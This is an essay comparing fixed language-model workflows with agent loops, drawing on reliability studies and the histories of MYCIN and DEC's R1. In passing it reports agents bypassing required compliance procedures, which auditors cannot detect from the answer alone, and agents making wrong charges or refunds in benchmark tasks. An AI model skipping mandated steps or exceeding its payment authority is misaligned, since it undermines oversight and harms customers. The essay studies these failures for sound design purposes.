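# Does the brittleness of rigid automation undercut the case for fixed language-model workflows?

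## What are fixed workflows and agent loops, and why are fixed ones called safer?

Programs that use a large language model to process documents, answer customers or write software take one of two forms, or a mixture of them. In a *fixed workflow*, code written in advance sets which steps run and in what order, though some steps may call a language model. In an *agent loop*, the model repeatedly chooses the next action, receives the result and decides when to stop. Much published advice favours fixed workflows for routine work because their behaviour is predictable. Older automation was predictable in the same way, but it still failed on cases its designers had not considered.

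### Model calls, tools and control flow

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces more. In a model call, another program sends the model a prompt and receives a reply. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides the prompt into standing instructions, context such as the conversation so far, and the task at hand. Because a model only produces text, it cannot open a file or move money itself, so programmers give it tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding program can run, such as one that looks up an order in a database. The prompt describes the tool, the model writes a request with the details filled in, and the program runs the function and usually puts the result into the next prompt. A system's permissions are the tools, data and actions it is technically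 able to use.

Control flow is the order in which a system's steps run, including its branches and repeats. Programming languages handle it exactly. A loop written to run five times runs five times, and a branch runs only if its condition holds. A language model offers no such guarantee, because the program running it normally samples each reply from a range of likely ones. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) gives the example of fetching a list of web pages, summarising each and writing a report. Three lines of code can go through the list and call the model only for the summaries. A model left in charge of the whole job may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early. The paper treats this as a structural fault that no gain in capability removes. A better model will make these mistakes less often, but it still can't guarantee that it won't make them.

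### Where the line runs

Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, engineers at the AI company Anthropic, drew a widely cited distinction in their December 2024 guide *Building effective agents*. They call a system a workflow if predefined code paths direct its models and tools, and an agent if the model directs its own process. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes a fixed workflow as one in which the model makes decisions only within its assigned step and has no authority over the overall structure.

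The Anthropic guide describes five workflow patterns. Prompt chaining feeds the output of one call into the next, often with a coded check in between. For example, one call drafts an outline, code tests it against set criteria, and another call writes the document. Routing uses one call to sort the input and send it down one of several prepared paths; a customer's message might go to the refund procedure or to technical support. Parallelisation runs several calls at once, either on separate parts of a job or on the same job so that the program can take a vote. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model breaks a task into subtasks, hands them to other calls and combines their results. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call produces a draft, a second criticises it, and the cycle repeats until the draft is good enough.

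Anthropic classes all five patterns as workflows, but two of them are hard to classify. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, suggests asking who controls the next action while the system is running. By that test, chaining and parallel calls are plainly fixed. So is routing, since a model picks the branch but a programmer has written out every branch beforehand. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, the central model makes up the subtasks for each input. Weber notes that some authors therefore class it with autonomous systems, in which a model, rather than the code, determines how many calls a task takes. The evaluator-optimizer pattern is fixed if the code caps the number of rounds, because a programmer can then list every possible path in advance. Without a cap, the model decides when to stop.

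Many systems mix fixed workflows and agent loops. A fixed workflow can hand one awkward step to an agent loop, and an agent loop can call an entire fixed workflow as a single tool. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) observes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that most agent systems in companies combine deterministic rules with some autonomy.

Many builders paste a company's written operating procedure into the prompt and ask the model to follow it. This looks like a fixed workflow but isn't one, because the model still controls the order of the steps. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four models procedures from 13 business domains in this way. The smallest model produced an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per domain, and as many as 44 on a single procedure. In their alternative, a server releases one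 instruction at a time and waits for the model to report before releasing the next, so the order no longer depends on how the model reads the document.

### One invoice, two designs

Take a company that pays its suppliers' invoices automatically. A fixed workflow for the job might have four steps.

1. *Classify.* A model call reads the incoming document and labels it an invoice, a credit note, a payment reminder or something else. Code sends everything except invoices to a clerk.
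2. *Extract.* A second model call copies out the supplier's name, the invoice number, the order number and the amount due. Code checks that each field is present and has the right format.
3. *Match.* Code looks up the order in the purchasing database and compares the supplier and the amount.
4. *Pay.* If they agree, code pays the amount into the bank account on file for that supplier. If they do not, the invoice goes to a clerk.

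The model reads and the code decides what happens next. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) describe one such system, an invoice tracker, in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, a study of 6,003 public templates from n8n, a platform for connecting applications. A user uploads an invoice through Slack, text recognition converts it to plain text, and Anthropic's model Claude extracts the fields. Code then repairs the format of Claude's reply, tidies the numbers, checks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing database records. A switch routes each item according to the result, sending ambiguous ones to a person, who marks them paid or unpaid or archives them. The tracker records payments but does not make them. Otherwise, it is close to the four steps above.

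Tang and colleagues caution that this template's checks catch malformed, duplicated or inconsistent output but do not fully compare the extracted values with the original invoice, so a misread amount can pass if nothing in the database conflicts with it. Many other templates have fewer checks. In 1,592 of the 6,003, a model's output can reach an outside action, such as sending a message, with no detected control in between, and only 167 require a person's approval before such an action. Public templates include tutorials and demonstrations, so the counts are better evidence of how people draw workflows than of how companies run them.

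An agent loop would do the same job from an instruction such as "pay the valid invoices in this mailbox", with tools for reading mail, recognising text, searching orders, writing to suppliers and making payments. A short program sends the model the instruction and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the cycle ends at an exit condition, such as a final answer with no tool request, an error, or a maximum number of turns.

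On an ordinary invoice, the model in an agent loop may well take the same four steps in the same order as the fixed workflow. The two designs differ on unusual cases, such as one invoice that covers two orders. The fixed workflow finds that the amount does not match and passes the invoice to a clerk. The model in the loop can search for the second order, add up the totals and pay, or write to the supplier and ask. It can also pay before looking for any order, unless the payment tool blocks it. Both systems may have the same permission to pay. IMDA distinguishes a system's "action-space", the range of things it can do, from its "autonomy", the freedom it has in deciding how to act. Fixing the steps reduces autonomy but does not change the action-space.

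### The argument for fixed steps

The case that the fixed design is safer is a chain of three claims:

1. The designers of a fixed workflow know in advance which steps can run and in what order.
2. Because they know the steps, they know in advance the ways in which the system can fail.
3. Because they know the possible failures, they can guard against each of them, and so the system is safer than one that makes up its steps as it goes.

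The claim about known steps is nearly true by definition, but it has practical uses. The common frameworks all represent a workflow as a graph of steps and links, which the developer fixes when building the system. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that a tool can therefore read the graph straight from the source code. Known steps also help auditors. When Schabert and Peters put procedures in the prompt for a "know your business" task, which checks the identity of business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that had bypassed the procedure. A bank that must show it carried out its checks cannot use such an answer, and nobody can tell from the answer alone that the procedure was bypassed.

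Fixing the order of steps is supposed to make failures known in advance because it rules out one family of errors and ties the rest to particular steps. An agent loop may repeat itself, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition, according to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*. In the invoice workflow, the payment step cannot run before the match unless the code has a bug. Each remaining failure belongs to one step: a wrong label, a misread amount, a missing order, or a payment that the bank rejects. An engineer can write a check for each. When something goes wrong, the record of the run shows where, which is why Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later and longer guide, counts easier debugging among the advantages of a set sequence.

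The argument that fixed workflows are safer rests on their checks. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that pauses to ask the user for a card number when it needs one. Code then tests the digits with a standard checksum and stores them in a variable. Later steps read the variable, so no model has to rewrite the number and risk changing a digit. Paying an invoice only into the account on file follows the same principle.

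Those who recommend fixed steps nearly always limit them to certain kinds of task. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that autonomy raises costs and lets errors compound. Its later guide lists document approval chains and compliance checks as good candidates for a fixed sequence. OpenAI reserves agents for work that rules have handled badly, such as refund decisions that need judgement or insurance claims full of free text, and says that otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice". *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) turns an expert's procedure into code that calls the model for bounded sub-tasks and never lets it decide the path. The method is meant for operations that demand strict adherence to procedure. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff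 Classification* (2026) applies the idea to assigning customs codes to goods, a task whose stages are stable and known beforehand. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) proposes that even personal assistants choose from a shared stock of vetted workflows.

Governments give similar advice. Singapore's framework for agentic AI advises organisations to bind agents to a set procedure for process-driven tasks and not leave them free to define every step, according to a trade-press account, Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom go further in restricting agents. Their joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells organisations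 to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It says other ways of handling repetitive work may carry less risk, but does not name fixed workflows as the alternative.

Not all of these sources claim that fixed workflows are safer. Anthropic's original guide promises "predictability and consistency", and the tariff paper promises lower variance, easier debugging and tighter control of costs, all of which are benefits of knowing the steps. Others present fixed procedure as a way to reduce risk, including the payments paper, the Singapore framework and *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, which seeks security as well as reliability from its vetted workflows.

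### The brittleness objection

Anthropic acknowledges that a fixed sequence loses flexibility on edge cases and new situations that do not fit its structure. Schabert and Peters accept a related drawback: a model that sees one step at a time cannot look ahead or make up for a mistake in the procedure. IBM, which sells automation software, more bluntly calls deterministic systems "brittle by design". Its example is robotic process automation (RPA), in which scripts follow preset rules to operate office software through its screens. A script that relies on a particular screen layout breaks when the layout changes.

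Brittleness here means performance that is good on the kinds of input the designers planned for but drops sharply on novel ones. Suppose the invoice company had used an old-fashioned script, with no language model, that read the amount due from a set position on the page. If a supplier redesigns its invoice so that the tax subtotal sits in that position, the script reads a well-formed number and continues. Every step runs in the planned order, but the result is wrong. The failure is loud if a later check stops the run, and silent if the wrong result is delivered as if it were right, as when the company pays the wrong sum and records the invoice as settled.

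Set out as premises, the objection goes like this:

1. Expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules to imitate a specialist), RPA scripts and ordinary software all had steps that their designers knew in advance.
2. They nevertheless failed on novel inputs, in ways that their designers had not foreseen.
3. So knowing the steps of a system is not enough for knowing its failures.
4. A fixed language-model workflow offers the same ground for confidence, namely known steps, and so that ground alone does not show it to be safer.

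The objection is that knowing a workflow's steps does not mean knowing how it will fail. It accepts that the steps are known and that a designer who knew the failures could guard against them, and it does not imply that agent loops are any safer. A defender of fixed workflows can reply that a step containing a model call may read a redesigned invoice that would have broken a script, or that novel inputs cause agent loops just as much trouble. Both replies depend on evidence about how the systems behave, so what follows examines whether knowing the steps is enough to know the failures.

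## Does a predictable sequence of steps make the results reliable?

Fixing the order of a system's steps makes it predictable in one respect, and it is easy to credit the system with more. People use the word "predictable" for at least six properties, or infer them from it:

1. *Same steps.* The system runs the same steps in the same order whenever it handles the same input.
2. *Same output.* The same input gives the same result on every run.
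3. *Right output.* The result is correct. How often this holds, over the inputs the system actually receives, is its reliability.
4. *Stability.* Accuracy holds up when conditions change, for instance when a supplier alters its invoice or a customer words a request differently.
5. *Warning.* The system gives some sign, such as a low confidence score, on the cases it is likely to get wrong.
6. *Limited damage.* When the system fails, the harm is small or someone can undo it.

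Writing the control flow in code ensures the same steps on every run. It also ensures the same output if no step involves chance, which is true of an ordinary script but usually not of a language-model call. The other four properties need separate evidence. The script that reads the amount due from a set position on the page has the first two properties but lacks the other four once a supplier's redesign puts the tax there. Given a bill for £1,200, including £200 tax, it takes the same steps and returns £200 every time. Its accuracy on that supplier's invoices falls from nearly perfect to zero, it gives no warning, and nothing in it limits the damage. If the redesign had put a five-digit order number there, the script would have tried to pay that many pounds.

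The same steps can produce different outputs when a model fills in the details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments it passes to them, such as a name or an amount. Ten runs of a task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences on average, and those sequences mostly contained the same tools. The invoice workflow runs extraction, matching and payment in the same order whether the model has read £1,200 or £1,700.

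Results can also be right without being the same. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 bug reports from open-source Python projects and ran each model on each report five times in an agent loop. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's patches (proposed code changes) for a given bug were the least alike, with an average similarity of 0.13, but it fixed the bug in 65% of runs, more than any other model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches were the most alike, at 0.42, and it fixed the bug in 50% of runs. Variation would matter more for an invoice, which has one correct amount, than for a bug, which often has several good fixes.

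### Measuring the properties separately

Standards in aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling set separate requirements for several of these properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses four dimensions from those standards to define twelve metrics for language-model agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What it asks | Metrics |
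|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs? | Success or failure on each task; mix of action types; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does accuracy hold when conditions change? | Accuracy with tool faults, with altered data formats and with reworded instructions, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence show where it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
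| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks with no violation; severity of the violations that occur |

Consistency covers both taking the same steps and producing the same output. Robustness corresponds to stability, and safety to limited damage. "Predictability" in this scheme means that the agent gives warning of likely failure, which is very different from what the word means in advice about workflows. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that gets 80% of its tasks right and states 80% confidence on every task is well calibrated but doesn't discriminate.

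Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the team used the 165 in its validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds, cancellations and booking changes. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the others. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters each reply, to zero. They then reworded the instructions, renamed and reformatted the data, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing.

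Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability, as the team defines it, improved only slightly. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its scores, averages each agent's consistency scores over both benchmarks. These averages range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task.

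Most agents handled failed tool calls and altered data formats. They were less reliable when the instructions were reworded but meant the same thing, and some lost about a quarter of their accuracy. This matters for any system that reads customers' messages, whether a developer or the model decides its steps.

Calibration improved markedly in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. Discrimination averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the same framework to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents' confidence tracked the number of command errors they encountered, which did not correlate with success.

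On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules in the airline tasks. Every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a later review, adds recoverability and governability as dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

The Princeton study tested only agent loops, so it provides no comparison with fixed workflows. One result does lend some support to constraints. Rewording the instructions did less harm on τ-bench than on GAIA, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer-service task permits only a narrow set of valid tool calls, which limits the damage a misreading can do. They also warn that they ran each benchmark with a single agent program and used a language model to judge violations.

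### A perfect score for failing every time

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to what people hope for from a fixed procedure. Each task's score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is *p*(1 − *p*). Variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, a task that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The scores rise again below one half, from 0.04 for two successes to 0.36 for one and 1 for none, so a system that fails every task on every run counts as perfectly consistent.

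The metric scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success because it is meant to be independent of accuracy. For example, two hypothetical agents could each be right 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, so it scores 1. The other succeeds on three runs out of five on every task, so it scores 0.04. The first is much easier to manage, since its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. But the score doesn't measure how often either agent is right.

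In the GAIA table on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of its attempts right and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the three highest-ranked agents. GPT-5.5 got 62.8% right but scored 0.60 for consistency. Agents with very different accuracy can also get the same overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. An agent with 25.7% accuracy and one with 76.2% both received 0.82.

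Models with similar consistency on the airline tasks can differ widely in accuracy and rule violations. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an outcome consistency of 0.76, an accuracy of 20.5%, and rule violations in 64% of tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists an outcome consistency of 0.80, an accuracy of 60.3%, and rule violations in 5% of tasks.

The formula also depends only on whether each run passed, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers gets the same perfect score as one that gives the same wrong answer five times. Scores from the study's first preprint are not comparable with these because an error in the original formula, since corrected, gave zero to every task with mixed results.

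Other measures take success into account. One, pass^k, which Rabanser and colleagues also discuss, counts a task only if all *k* runs succeed, so a system that always fails scores 0. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes up the Princeton metrics but does not combine them into one number. It calls for a minimum result on the measures, set before testing begins. That seems sounder for a payment system, where a high consistency score should not make up for wrong payments.

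Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition cannot yet apply to general-purpose agents, partly because nobody can specify the mix of requests such an agent will meet. The definition is easier to apply to a system that pays a company's invoices, because the company receives a particular mix. How many of those invoices are of a kind nobody planned for can determine which design makes fewer mistakes.

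### How many novel inputs it takes

Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 3% are novel. All the figures here are invented. The fixed workflow gets 99% of planned invoices and 5% of novel ones right. The agent loop gets 97% of planned invoices and 70% of novel ones right.

| | Fixed workflow | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,700 planned invoices | 97 | 291 |
| Errors on 300 novel invoices | 285 | 90 |
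| Total errors | 382 | 381 |

Both designs are about 96.2% reliable, but their errors are distributed differently. Three-quarters of the workflow's errors come from 3% of its inputs, while three-quarters of the agent's errors occur on invoices its designers had planned for.

The tie depends on the share of novel invoices. Call that share *n*. Let *a* be the workflow's lead in accuracy on planned inputs and *b* the agent's lead on novel ones. Per invoice received, the workflow avoids *a*(1 − *n*) errors that the agent would make, and the agent avoids *bn* errors that the workflow would make. The designs break even when these are equal:

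*a*(1 − *n*) = *bn*, so *n* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02 and *b* is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, so the break-even share is 0.02/0.67, or about 3%. If 1% of the invoices were novel, the workflow would make 194 errors and the agent 327. At 10%, the workflow would make 1,040 errors and the agent 570.

Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the break-even share. If the agent got only 15% of novel invoices right, *b* would shrink to 0.10 and the break-even share would rise to about 17%. If agents failed on novel inputs as often as workflows do, *b* would be zero and the workflow would do better on any mix that contained some planned inputs. A defender of fixed workflows can reply that a model step can read a redesigned invoice, or that agents struggle with novel inputs too. Both replies are claims that *b* is small, and testing them requires measured comparisons of the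 two designs.

The formula also gives every error the same cost. Suppose an agent's average error costs twice as much as a workflow's, perhaps because an agent that can write to suppliers can do more kinds of harm. The agent's error rates then count double, at 6% on planned and 60% on novel invoices, against 1% and 95% for the workflow. The costs are equal when 0.05(1 − *n*) = 0.35*n*, so the break-even share of novel invoices rises from 3% to 12.5%. A workflow's failure can also cost little. If it stops at a novel invoice and passes it to a clerk, the company loses a few minutes of the clerk's time and pays nothing wrongly.

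Designers who test only on the kinds of invoice they foresaw treat *n*, the share of novel invoices, as zero. They will choose the workflow because it scores 99% against the other design's 97%. Whether that choice is right depends on the actual value of *n* and on each design's accuracy on novel invoices, and their test cannot measure either.

### Errors that repeat

Two systems that make the same number of errors can take very different amounts of work to correct. When a script pays a supplier the tax instead of the total, it does so every time. An engineer can run the same invoice again, find the rule that reads the wrong position and correct it. That one repair covers every later invoice with the same layout, and a search of the records finds the earlier ones. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about two models of equal accuracy. If one model always fails on the same identifiable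 tasks, its owners can debug those tasks or put guardrails around them, which they can't do if the failures fall on different tasks each time.

Until someone notices the error, however, it affects every similar case. If the supplier sends 40 invoices a month and nobody notices for three months, the company gets all 120 payments wrong. The hypothetical agent, which is right on 70% of novel invoices, would get about 36 wrong. Its errors would be harder to diagnose, since a second attempt at the same invoice might well succeed. But they might draw attention sooner, because the correct payments would contrast with the wrong ones. Novel inputs also tend to arrive in batches. If all 300 in the example came from one redesigned template, a script would probably get either all of them right or all of them wrong, and its average of 5% would describe neither outcome.

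Agent loops also repeat errors. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 submitted a patch in every one of its 250 runs and fixed the bug in 44% of them. On 19 of the 50 tasks, it submitted a patch all five times and all five failed. Failed patches for the same task averaged 0.85 on a measure of similarity in meaning, against 0.53 for patches to unrelated tasks, so the model was misreading the bug report in much the same way on each run. Mehta borrows two terms from psychological testing, where a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same score and valid if the score reflects what it is supposed to measure. An operator who counted only completed runs would give this agent a perfect score, though more than half of its patches failed.

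Rerunning the system and taking a majority vote, a common remedy for random mistakes, does little to correct errors of this kind. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examined the practice of trusting a model's answer if it stays the same when the question changes in form but not in meaning. In 5.24% of 23,170 observations, the answers were highly consistent but wrong. In 77.7% of those cases, all three versions of the question got the same wrong answer, so a vote among them could not have corrected it.

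Agreement between runs is still some evidence of correctness. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) finds, across 8,000 runs, that agents that act the same way from run to run are more often right. On easy questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent cases was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 6.8 for GPT-5, and close to zero for Claude, which rarely missed them. On hard questions the association reversed. Graders marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers worded differently, which still leaves about 60% of the consistent cases wrong. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found that pairs of successful runs of a customer-service task had a similarity score of 0.95, compared with 0.40 for pairs of failed runs. But one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, never solved 31 of 50 airline tasks, and its consistency there predicted success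 worse than chance. Consistency seems to be a fair sign of correctness on work that a system can mostly do, but a poor one on hard cases, where such a sign would be most useful.

An error that repeats is also not always easy to fix. A script's fault sits in a line of code that an engineer can change, but there is no such line when a model misreads a document the same way each time. Mehta tested two extra instructions. GPT-5's success rate was 44.4% without them, 46.0% when it was told to state its understanding of the bug before editing, and 44.0% when it was told to write a failing test first. A fixed workflow with a model step can have the same problem, and fixes may not last. Vinay (2025) notes in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that a new version of the underlying model can break previously stable behaviour even if the workflow's steps haven't changed.

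Vinay also describes output that has a valid form but breaks a business rule, so the software accepts it without raising an error. A £200 payment against a £1,200 bill would be an example if no later check compares the two amounts. An engineer can more easily repair an error that repeats, but only after somebody finds it, and the invoice company would probably first learn of it from a supplier's complaint.

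## What did rule-based automation do with inputs nobody had planned for?

The brittleness objection rests on the history of expert systems, ordinary software and RPA scripts. Much of that history is known only from anecdotes, but three cases are better documented: MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University; R1, which worked out how to assemble computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC); and the guidance software of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up in flight in 1996.

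### Rules and an inference engine

The two main parts of an expert system are a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds if-then rules, which programmers write after interviewing specialists. The inference engine is a general program that applies those rules to the facts of one case. In R1, the engine kept the facts in a working memory and compared the rules with them. It chose one rule whose conditions all held and carried out that rule's action, which added or changed a fact. The change let other rules match, and the cycle repeated.

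*R1* (McDermott, 1980) translates two of the program's rules into plain English. One applies when the program is assigning devices to modules and a disk drive that needs two connections is still unassigned. If the program has established which type of controller the drive needs, and two controllers of that type have nothing attached, it assigns the drive to both and records the link. R1 had 772 rules at that point. An average test order took 1,056 rule firings, and after each one about three different rules could fire next.

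McDermott could therefore read every rule but could not list every path through them. In that respect, R1 was less fixed than the four-step invoice workflow. But people had written everything it could do, so it is a fair test of whether people who write a system's steps in advance know how it will fail.

### MYCIN inside its domain

MYCIN advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, for infectious meningitis. Physicians answered its questions about the patient by typing single words or set phrases. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on choosing drugs before a laboratory has identified the organism.

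A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases without altering the program. They gave the same summaries to five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. These eight could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

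Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and nobody told them that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each judge rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases a majority of judges accepted, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
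|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but by only two ratings out of 80. The researchers' statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The safer conclusion is that the program performed about as well as they did.

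MYCIN's score of 65% was also better than it sounds, because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did. The other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The hospital's own physicians never missed a treatable organism either, but they did so by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, the patient needed only one or none.

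All ten patients had infectious meningitis. The cases were hard, but the rules covered that kind of case, so the study measured performance on planned inputs. Yu and colleagues attributed part of the result to the program's thoroughness, since a physician may fail to think of a rare disease, whereas MYCIN always considered every disease in its knowledge base. The study did not test MYCIN on diseases missing from that knowledge base.

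### Cholera and an unknown bacterium

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits.

The programmers finished MYCIN before scientists understood the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, a type of pneumonia. If a physician typed the name of a new bacterium, the program replied "unrecognized response", which didn't help the patient but couldn't be mistaken for advice.

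In the other example, the user entered that the patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, and MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid. Without replacement fluids, the patient would most likely have died long before the course ended.

McCarthy's account of what the program could represent helps explain the omission. The program's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death, so no rule could compare the speed of the drug with the speed of the disease. The recommendation was sensible as a choice of drug to kill the organism, but the program could not detect that the case raised a different question.

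The new bacterium caused a loud failure because its name was missing from MYCIN's vocabulary, while the cholera bacterium caused a silent one because its name was present and passed the program's only check. How far each novel input lay from MYCIN's specialty had little to do with the difference.

No patient received this advice. McCarthy was testing the program, which never went into production use, and he expected any physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits. Some of the experts he asked would have sold it to doctors if it was kept up to date, while others thought it was usable only in experiments because it could not detect its own limitations.

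### R1 and the cost of keeping up

R1 did go into regular use. DEC let its customers combine components from a catalogue of several hundred, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Orders often lacked a part that the machine needed to work. R1 had to add the missing parts and draw diagrams for the technicians who assembled the computer. DEC had already tried and failed to write conventional programs for the job.

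In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how the knowledge in the program he built grew. The prototype DEC saw in April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. By September the program had about 750 rules. McDermott observed that it had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

DEC then gave R1 the 50 most recent orders, and six experts spent an hour or more checking its output for each one. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a level of detail that human configurers did not work out. McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected them all. People at DEC expected that the program would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. Instead, from May to the end of 1980, the staff who supervised R1 in the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

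That figure overstates the program's errors. A DEC engineer investigated each report and, by McDermott's account, the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes: a wrong component description in the database, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a data-entry mistake, and a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report. If each order had at most one report, each class affected about 8% of orders, and the first three, which were R1's own fault, together affected about 24%.

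The validation test had also found 24 mistakes per hundred orders (12 in 50). The two rates are not strictly comparable, since different people did the checking and the average order had grown more complex. Still, correcting every mistake the test exposed does not seem to have made the program much more accurate on new orders. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed "only a tiny fraction of the set of possible orders".

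A missing rule could also cause errors without any warning. When two rules matched, the engine applied the more specific one, so a rule for an exception overrode the general rule. If nobody had written the exception, the general rule fired. R1 also never tested whether it had placed a component correctly. When no more rules matched, it treated the current subtask as finished. This made the program simple and easy to extend, but it meant that R1 could not distinguish a finished subtask from one its rules did not cover. DEC relied on a technical editor to check each set of diagrams before the technicians used it.

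The rule base kept growing after DEC's own staff took it over:

| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Additions for special situations |
| Mid-1980 | about 500 | McDermott's team rewrote the program |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New functions, and repairs after problem reports |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | DEC had extended the program to all its VAX-11 computers built in the United States |
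| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules were changing each year |

The last two counts come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987). XCON was DEC's name for R1. If half of 6,200 rules changed each year, DEC's programmers were changing about 60 a week.

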